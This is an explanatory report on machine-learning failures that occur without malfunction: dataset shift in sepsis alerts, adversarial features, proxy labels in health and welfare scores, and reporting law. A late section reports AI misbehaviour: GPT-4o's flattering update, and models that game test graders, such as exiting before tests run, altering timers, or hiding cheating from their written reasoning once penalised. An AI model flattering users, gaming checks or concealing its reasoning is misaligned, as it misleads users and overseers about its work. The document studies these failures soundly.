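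In April 2020 the same hospital switched the alerts off. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts, which occurred because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They call this kind of shift a major driver of "AI system malfunction", although the software was still working as specified.

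Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% in the third week before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. Over the same period, hospitals cancelled elective surgery and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If all 953 patients with alerts had stayed, that fall alone would have raised the share to 14%. The number of alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day. The additional alerts may have been false, or the remaining patients may have been sicker and the alerts correct. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not measure accuracy. The later paper, which shares an author (Singh) with the earlier one, says only that the increase "could have resulted from dataset shift".

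Slower changes are easier to measure. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

Results for the first Epic model vary so much between sites that Michigan's AUC of 0.63 is a poor summary of its performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 with extreme differences between sites, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

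Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Yet to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With thresholds set this way, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, depending on the site.

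Local data had therefore not removed the differences between hospitals. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis that starts outside the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* likewise reports that the original model did worse at hospitals where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to predict in some patients, whatever data the model learned from. A higher error rate among such patients would not show that the model had relied on a shortcut, or that more training data from their hospital would help.

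### Equal scores, different models

In the 95-to-50 example, the training data favoured the bad rule, since a model that ignored the sticker scored lower on the test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls this a structural failure and distinguishes it from underspecification, where good and bad rules score equally, as they did with the original stickers.

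Its simplest example is an epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the early case counts fit both pairs equally well. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. The forecast therefore depends on the starting values the programmer happens to choose for the fit.

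Neural networks behave similarly. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the seed. The networks' AUCs varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one.

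A developer can investigate the cause of a failure by retraining the model several times. If every version fails in the same way, the cause is probably in the data or the objective. If only some versions fail, the training procedure did not determine whether the model would fail. "Distribution shift" is then an incomplete explanation, because other models from the same procedure handled the same shift. The developer could have tested for the difference before choosing a model to sell, if someone had thought of the right test.

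### Adversarial examples: bugs or features?

People can also cause a distribution shift on purpose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such errors result from the models' "sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data". Researchers had previously tended to regard them as aberrations.

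In their definitions, a feature f is a number that one can compute from an image x, and y is the correct label, either +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an adversary makes the worst alteration δ that the rules permit:

E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label in ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the image can make it predict the wrong label. Ordinary training rewards features only for predicting the label, so a network will learn non-robust features along with features such as ears and tails.

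To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each picture in a training set until a standard network put it in another, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and about 10% for guessing among the ten classes. In a harder version, they always moved pictures of one class to the same other class, so a network that relied on what a person sees would consistently choose the wrong class. The new network still got 43.7% right. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

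Two replies narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify normal photographs. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Adversarial examples may also be less strange to people than they seem. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which label a machine would give to most of the adversarial images they saw.

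Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found that some attacks use features of the data and others use adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same procedure and different random seeds. If an altered image also changed the answers of the other four, they attributed the attack to a feature. Otherwise, they classed it as a bug. Many of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly used features. The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked network correctly classified about 86% of the examples built not to fool the other networks, compared with less than 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

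Neither kind is a malfunction. A non-robust feature also differs from a shortcut such as the blue sticker because it keeps predicting the right answer in new photographs until someone tampers with them. Retraining with another seed might remove a bug of the kind Crawford and colleagues describe, but it would probably not remove a non-robust feature, because the new network would learn it from the same data.

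### What a finding has to show

An investigator who attributes errors to "distribution shift" should say what changed and give figures for it from both the training data and use. She should then show that the model makes more errors on the changed cases, using the same definition of an error. The Michigan comparison of 2021 used a different definition, and the count of alerts in 24 hospitals did not measure errors. She also has to connect the change to the errors. If the apple sorter returns to its old accuracy when she leaves russets out of the count, russets are a good explanation. If it does equally badly on the smooth red apples, she should look for another cause, perhaps a dirty lens.

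Someone who says a model uses a shortcut is making a claim about how it reaches its answers, so they need to name the feature and change it while leaving the rest of the input alone. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the markers, and used random patches to check that disturbing just any part of the image did not have the same effect. A heat map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output, can suggest which feature to change but is weaker evidence by itself. The person making the claim also has to show that the feature fails to predict the right answer in the setting where the harm occurred. Makers often keep their training data secret, but anyone who can run the model on altered inputs can do at least some of this testing.

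The terms "distribution shift" and "shortcut" are easy to misuse without such evidence. Every photograph a car takes is new, so any mistake can be blamed on a lack of similar training data. Any wrong answer can likewise be blamed on the model having learned something superficial. Used this way, the terms add nothing to the fact that the model was wrong. A model with a 5% error rate on its own training distribution will make mistakes without any shift, and it is rarely possible to tell from a single accident whether it was one of those. The dataset behind the Tesla that crashed in 2016 contained no trailer sides, but this shows only that a shift was possible, unless we also know how often the system missed trailers and whether pictures of them would have helped.

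To find out why the car hit the moose, an investigator could test its detector on a few hundred pictures of moose and as many of deer, which were in the training data, all taken on similar roads at noon and at dusk. If the detector misses most of the moose and few of the deer at both times of day, the lack of moose in the training data is a good explanation. If it misses both animals at dusk and neither at noon, the problem is poor light, and training it on daylight pictures of moose would not have prevented the collision.

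## Proxy labels and misspecified objectives

A model can also fail without any distribution shift or shortcut. The apple sorter trained on sale prices predicted those prices well, but price was the wrong label for its task.

### The gap between a label and a target

Write Y* for the quantity people care about, Y for the label in the training data, and D for the gap between them:

Y* = Y + D

Training moves a model's score towards the average of Y among similar cases. The calculation does not use D, and a test that compares the score with Y cannot reveal D.

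Suppose a score predicts the label equally well for two groups, A and B, so that people with score s have the same average label in both. Any difference in their average target at that score then comes from the gap:

E[Y* | s, A] − E[Y* | s, B] = E[D | s, A] − E[D | s, B]

If D is the same for everyone, the score is off by a constant but still ranks people correctly. If D varies from person to person but has the same average in both groups, the score misranks some people without bias towards either group. The score is biased between the groups when the averages differ.

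Suppose two patients each need care worth $10,000 a year. One gets all of it, while the other lives far from a clinic and gets 80%. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives them scores of 10,000 and 8,000, so the first patient ranks higher in any queue ordered by score. The second would have to need $12,500 of care to get the same score.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) uses "label bias" for a systematic mismatch between the label and the target that differs between groups. This can happen even when the label is a measurement of the target quantity. Pulse oximeters, for example, measure blood oxygen, which is what doctors want to know, but they make larger errors on darker skin. The mismatch can also affect every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) discusses diabetes risk scores that use a doctor's diagnosis as the label. Because some people with diabetes never see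 a doctor about it, the scores underestimate the risk for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

### A health score trained on costs

Many US hospitals run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider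 anyone above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach a given score. All the patients had insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the lower spending, including transport, work, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. The gap did not show up in average spending because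 Black patients in the sample were sicker and cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score without the health difference by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital would automatically identify for the program from 17.7% to 46.5%. People often misread this result, the study's best known. Both figures describe patients identified for the program, not patients enrolled, although the paper's summary calls them "receiving additional help". Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, so doctors had corrected a little of the bias.

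The simulation also used patients' actual later health, which cannot be known in advance. A more realistic experiment compared three new models trained on the hospital's data with the same inputs and method but different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
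| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted one another's labels fairly well, which is why cost had looked like a good stand-in for health. The choice of label still made a nearly twofold difference in the number of Black patients in the top group.

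After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, the 84% reduction that later accounts quote. This figure measures the reduction in bias in the scores on the developer's own data, and is not evidence that any patient received different care.

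### The vendor, the regulators and later studies

The product was Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, New York's financial regulator and health commissioner told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that health systems and doctors could address the gaps in care the program identified.

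New York's financial regulator later wrote a more general test. In guidance from July 2024, it told insurers to assess their AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination, and to look for a less biased alternative if a system affects one group disproportionately. Insurers are responsible even for tools that someone else supplies, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. But the guidance covers underwriting and pricing, so it would not apply to a hospital's care-management score.

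Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released synthetic data with similar statistical patterns. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the commercial score in those data into a prediction of illness. The average prediction was 1.35 chronic conditions per patient, close to the observed 1.36. But for the third of patients who had hypertension and many earlier illnesses, the prediction was too low by an average of 0.78 conditions, and it was too high in the four healthier groups.

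The score underestimated illness by 0.65 more conditions for Black patients than for white patients, and Modenesi and colleagues found two patterns behind this difference. Black patients were more likely to be in the hypertension group, where the score was too low for everyone, and within that group it was even lower for Black patients. When the researchers trained a new model on illness instead of cost, the overall racial difference shrank to 0.13 conditions. Their model trained on cost overestimated women's illnesses relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

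Someone who cannot get a better label may still be able to choose better inputs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* showed that adding inputs can make a model better at predicting its label but worse at predicting the target (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024). Its main example is a score that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crimes.

Suppose police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. One person in each neighbourhood has four past arrests, so the first has committed about 8 offences and the second about 16. If they go on to commit 10 and 14 more, the first can expect 5 further arrests and the second 3.5. A model given their neighbourhoods correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, and so ranks the less frequent offender as the greater risk. A model given only the number of past arrests scores them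 the same.

The general result compares a model that uses inputs X and Z with one that uses only X, when both predict the label Y as well as their inputs allow:

(error with X and Z) − (error with X only) ≥ −2 × E[Cov(f(X, Z), Y* | X)]

Error here means the average squared distance from the target Y*. If, among people with the same X, higher scores from the fuller model tend to go with lower values of the target, the covariance is negative and the right-hand side is positive, so adding Z increases the error on the real task. Using the synthetic hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one cost model on 150 inputs and another on 128 of them, which excluded past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases at every program size they tried, and it selected more Black patients.

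*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a guide by Obermeyer and others that urges developers to focus on the target variable, "not the variables the algorithm uses to predict it". This advice holds when a better label is available. When none is, leaving out some inputs can recover part of the loss from using a proxy label, but developers must then make assumptions about a target they cannot observe.

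### Amsterdam's welfare score

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications an employee should investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found something wrong. The model used 15 pieces of information, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, stated before the city tried it on live cases that the model could pick out applications to investigate better than a staff member.

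Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm, tested on applications from 2021 and 2022, was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then changed how much each training example counted, which removed most of that difference. In a 2023 pilot the bias reversed, with more false flags for Dutch applicants than for others. There were also 22% more false flags for women than for men. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and the city stopped it that November.

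The city's own, more favorable summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Lighthouse Reports depended on totals that the city calculated for it, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. According to all the accounts, nobody could show that the model was free of discrimination.

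The labels used to train Smart Check may have been biased. The label "investigation worthy" came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation. If employees had been quicker to apply it to foreigners, the model would have learned to do the same, but nobody has shown that they were. The city's check of its old procedure found that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often, which doesn't fit a simple account of the model copying caseworkers' bias. A direct test would have several investigators judge the same files with the applicants' names and nationalities removed.

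The training data contained only applications that had already looked suspicious to someone, because people whom nobody had investigated left no label. More than half of these applications were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. Perfectly consistent investigators would not have corrected this skew. The city would have had to investigate a random sample of applications, which would have meant bothering many people who had given no cause for suspicion.

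The threshold was a separate choice. Smart Check flagged every application that scored above 0.56. If half the training cases were positive but only 7% of real applications are, and positive and negative cases otherwise look the same in training and in practice, a score of 0.56 corresponds to about a 9% chance that an application is positive. Under these assumptions, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93 to flag only applications that were more likely than not to be positive. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not explain why the false flags shifted from foreign applicants to Dutch ones.

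The care-management score is a clearer example of a label problem. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score across the range that mattered for the program, so moving the threshold would not have removed the difference. Training on more patients' records would only have produced more precise estimates of the wrong quantity.

### What an engagement objective rewards

A social media feed has no label for "worth reading", so companies train models to predict what users will do with a post. A typical ranking score adds up the predicted actions:

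score = Σ wₖ × P(action k)

P is the chance that the user takes an action, such as a click or a comment, and w is a weight the company chooses.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected users to spend less time on the site as a result, so the change was an attempt to find a better proxy than time spent. According to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a like earned one point, a simple reshare five and a significant comment 30.

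The ranking formula gives a like 1 point and a comment 30, whether the comment is an insult or a congratulation. A friend's holiday photograph with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post that starts a quarrel, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 and appears higher up. According to the Wall Street Journal, Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts.

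Experiments that change the ranking can show how much of this the objective caused, which internal documents cannot do. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the engagement-based feed of Twitter, now X, with a chronological one for about 800 users. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but it may also have shown them more posts from their own side.

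Effects on what people believe are smaller. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political polarisation did not measurably change. For *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in X users' feeds for ten days, and feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

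An engagement objective changes what people see, sometimes in ways they dislike. Whether it makes them more hostile depends on which posts the alternative ranking removes. A chronological feed is also a poor standard of safety, since it increased exposure to untrustworthy sources.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

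OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses why a ChatGPT update made the model more sycophantic. In post-training, OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate the model's answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

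A example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. Raising their share to 30% makes training favour the flattering answer, by 0.69 to 0.68, even though neither signal has changed.

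OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' response. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used as a reward in training, so it could not reveal the gap between those ratings and the intended behaviour. Similarly, checking Impact Pro's predictions against costs could not reveal that it underestimated illness.

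This explanation comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. Still, the incident differs from Impact Pro in a way that matters for defining a defect, because the update departed from its developer's specification. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. UnitedHealth, by contrast, could say that Impact Pro met its specification.

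### Models that satisfy the grader

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records a person's opinion. For programming tasks, developers often use an automatic grader instead, such as a set of tests that the model's code must pass. Passing the tests is still a proxy for doing the task, although it looks like a much better label than a rating. When a model earns the score in a way its developers did not want, researchers call this reward hacking.

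*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that learned to exploit its grader during training. For instance, it learned to make a program exit before the tests ran, which the grader counted as a pass. The researchers could often spot such tricks by reading the model's written reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that mentioned cheating, which was itself a proxy for cheating, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

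Reward hacking can also appear after training. The evaluation group METR found it in 39 of 128 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at difficult research-engineering tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In one case, the model was asked to make a program faster and altered the timer. When asked afterwards whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, o3 answered that it did not. The instructions were therefore probably clear enough, and the behaviour came from what training had rewarded.

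It is hard to tell cheating from honest success by a model's score on ordinary tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this by altering tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass such a test only by ignoring the instructions, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time in one version with realistic software tasks. This is not a general rate of cheating, because it depended heavily on the wording of the instructions and the model's access to the tests. But the method shows that a developer can measure the gap between what a grader rewards and what the task requires before selling the model.

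### Is a bad proxy a design defect?

US law usually considers a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Plaintiffs have sued over feeds and chatbots on related theories, but the care-management score is the best test of this definition because the evidence about it is so complete. People chose the label before release, and that choice affected every copy. The alternative label used the same inputs and training method. The risk was foreseeable because researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs.

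One reply is that every label is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) accepts that measurement bias is inevitable. The better label in Obermeyer's experiment has the same weakness to some degree. A chronic condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it, and the diabetes example shows that diagnosis also depends on access to care. The new scores probably still contained some bias that the 84% figure could not reflect. As Modenesi and colleagues note, an audit against a recorded outcome cannot find bias in that outcome.

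*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) takes the reply further. A hospital may want to know how ill a patient would become without treatment, but records show only how ill patients became with the treatment they got. No choice among recorded labels fully solves that problem. The paper still reserves the word "proxy" for labels that are a different kind of thing from the target, as cost is from illness, because developers can often replace those. This distinction seems right. A maker who used the best available label can reasonably argue that all labels are imperfect, but that defence is weak if the same database contained a better one.

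The other reply is that the deployer chose how to use the score. Impact Pro predicted costs accurately and would have suited an insurer setting next year's budget. Hospitals decided to use the score to allocate places in a program, set the thresholds and told doctors how to respond. They also had a financial interest in finding expensive patients, since reducing costs was one of the program's aims. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a related problem, "omitted payoffs bias", in which the predicted outcome leaves out things that people care about. A maker cannot know everything that each customer cares about.

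But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs so that hospitals could direct help to patients who had them. A maker that sells a score for that purpose can't claim that the purpose was the customer's idea. That defense would be stronger for a product sold plainly as a cost forecast, with a warning that equal scores do not mean equal illness. It isn't available to Amsterdam or OpenAI, because each deployed the model it built.

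Following industry custom also gives a manufacturer some protection. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used products of this kind by how accurately they predicted costs, so the manufacturer was doing what its industry did. That matters when deciding whether the manufacturer was careless, but it matters less when deciding whether a safer design was available, because an entire industry can choose the same poor label.

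### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would compare the product with a version that differs only in its label or objective. Both should have the same inputs, training method and number of places to fill, as in Obermeyer's experiment with three labels. If the tester also changes the data or the threshold, they cannot tell which change affected the result.

The tester then needs a measure closer to the purpose than either label. For a care-management score, this could be blood pressure and laboratory results from a sample of patients whom the researchers examine themselves, including people who seldom see a doctor. For a feed, it could be what users say about individual posts a day later, and for a chatbot, experts' ratings of its answers to people with bad plans. The comparison should also include what gets worse under the new label. The health label raised the top group's share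 of chronic conditions from 10.5% to 14.8%, but it lowered that group's share of costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, and a hospital whose program exists mainly to save money might reasonably object to that.

The tester should choose the measure of fairness in advance, because the same model can look biased against either group depending on the measure. Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam's original model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among people who had done nothing to deserve an investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. It wrongly flagged 18% of all non-Dutch applicants and 14% of all Dutch applicants. But 40% of the Dutch applicants it flagged did not deserve an investigation, compared with 33% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged. When the true rates differ between groups, improving one of these measures generally worsens another. Before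 the pilot, Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, and gave its reasons.

The test should also compare the model with the procedure it would replace. When Amsterdam ended the pilot, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. A model can be worse than an available alternative model and still better than the people who did the work before. The comparison with the other model bears on whether the design is defective, and the comparison with the people bears on whether a city should switch the model off.

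Few of these comparisons require hindsight. Impact Pro's manufacturer repeated Obermeyer's analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients soon after the researchers contacted it. It could have compared how ill patients with equal scores were before it sold the product, if someone there had thought to check the score against a measure other than cost.

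## Incident reporting rules that ask for a malfunction

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in Impact Pro by comparing its scores with health records at one hospital. Regulators cannot count on researchers to do this for every product, so they require companies to report when something goes wrong. Which failures investigators see depends largely on how that duty is worded, and a duty to report malfunctions may not cover failures in a product that behaves exactly as it was trained to.

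Imagine software that flags chest scans showing a blood clot in the lungs. According to its label, it flags 90% of scans with a clot. At one hospital, 40 patients a month have a clot, so the software misses about four, and a radiologist who also reads every scan usually catches them. The hospital then buys new scanners, whose images differ slightly from those in the training data. The software now flags only 75% of scans with a clot and misses about ten patients a month, although its code and weights have not changed and the scanners work well.

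### The US rule on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software like this as a medical device. Under the federal rule (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*), the manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again.

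The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) counts inadequate design, labelling and user error among the ways a device can contribute to a death. If a patient dies after the software misses a clot, the manufacturer therefore can't decline to report the death just because nothing malfunctioned. But if the radiologist catches every clot in time, the duty to report depends on whether the software has malfunctioned.

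The rule defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended", and the specifications include every claim on the label. This is wider than the everyday sense of the word. The label claimed 90% and the software now achieves 75%, so a failure as trained can be a malfunction in the FDA's sense even though nothing has broken. Separate rules in the eCFR on monitoring devices after sale define "device failure" in much the same way.

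The manufacturer can still dispute that conclusion. If the label lists the scanner models the software works with, and the new ones are not among them, the 90% claim does not cover them and the hospital has arguably misused the product. A single missed clot does not contradict the label either, since a 90% claim allows for one miss in ten.

### Incidents and trends under EU device law

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) governs medical devices in the European Union. As adopted, it defined an incident as any malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance, any inadequate information from the manufacturer, or any undesirable side-effect. The software's detection rate fell on this hospital's scans. That is a deterioration in performance, though the manufacturer might object that every weight was the same as before, because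 software has a detection rate only on actual scans.

An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. This can include a clot that the device missed but the radiologist caught in time. The manufacturer must report every serious incident except expected side-effects that it has documented and quantified in advance. For those side-effects, and for incidents that are not serious, it must report any statistically significant increase in frequency or severity that could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The term "side-effect" fits a missed clot poorly, but trend reporting suits a product that makes a known share of mistakes even when it works well.

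If the software still missed only 10% of clots, ten or more misses among 40 patients would happen in about one month out of 200. The hospital could therefore see the decline in its own figures within weeks, but the manufacturer might not see it for years if it adds up the figures from all its customers. If 50 hospitals of the same size use the software, they would expect 200 misses a month in total. Chance alone often moves that total by 13 or more in either direction, so six extra misses at one hospital would not stand out. To find them, the manufacturer has to break the figures down by hospital or by type of scanner.

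Another weakness of trend reporting is that the manufacturer supplies the baseline. A company that declares a miss rate of 20% has less to report later than one that declares 10%, though the higher rate may make its software harder to sell.

### The AI Act and the OECD definition

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in many industries, uses broader wording. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The "or" implies that an incident need not be a malfunction. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 supports this reading. Its examples include misclassifications and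 significant drops in accuracy, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

For medical devices, the European Union (2024) limited the reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights, presumably because device law already covers harm to health. If the scan reader missed a clot and the patient died, the death would not be reportable under the AI Act. A decline in its performance that mostly affected patients of one ethnic group might be, if it amounted to unlawful discrimination. The Act matters more for products that device law doesn't cover. A welfare score such as Amsterdam's could cause a serious incident by discriminating against applicants, even without a malfunction or an injury.

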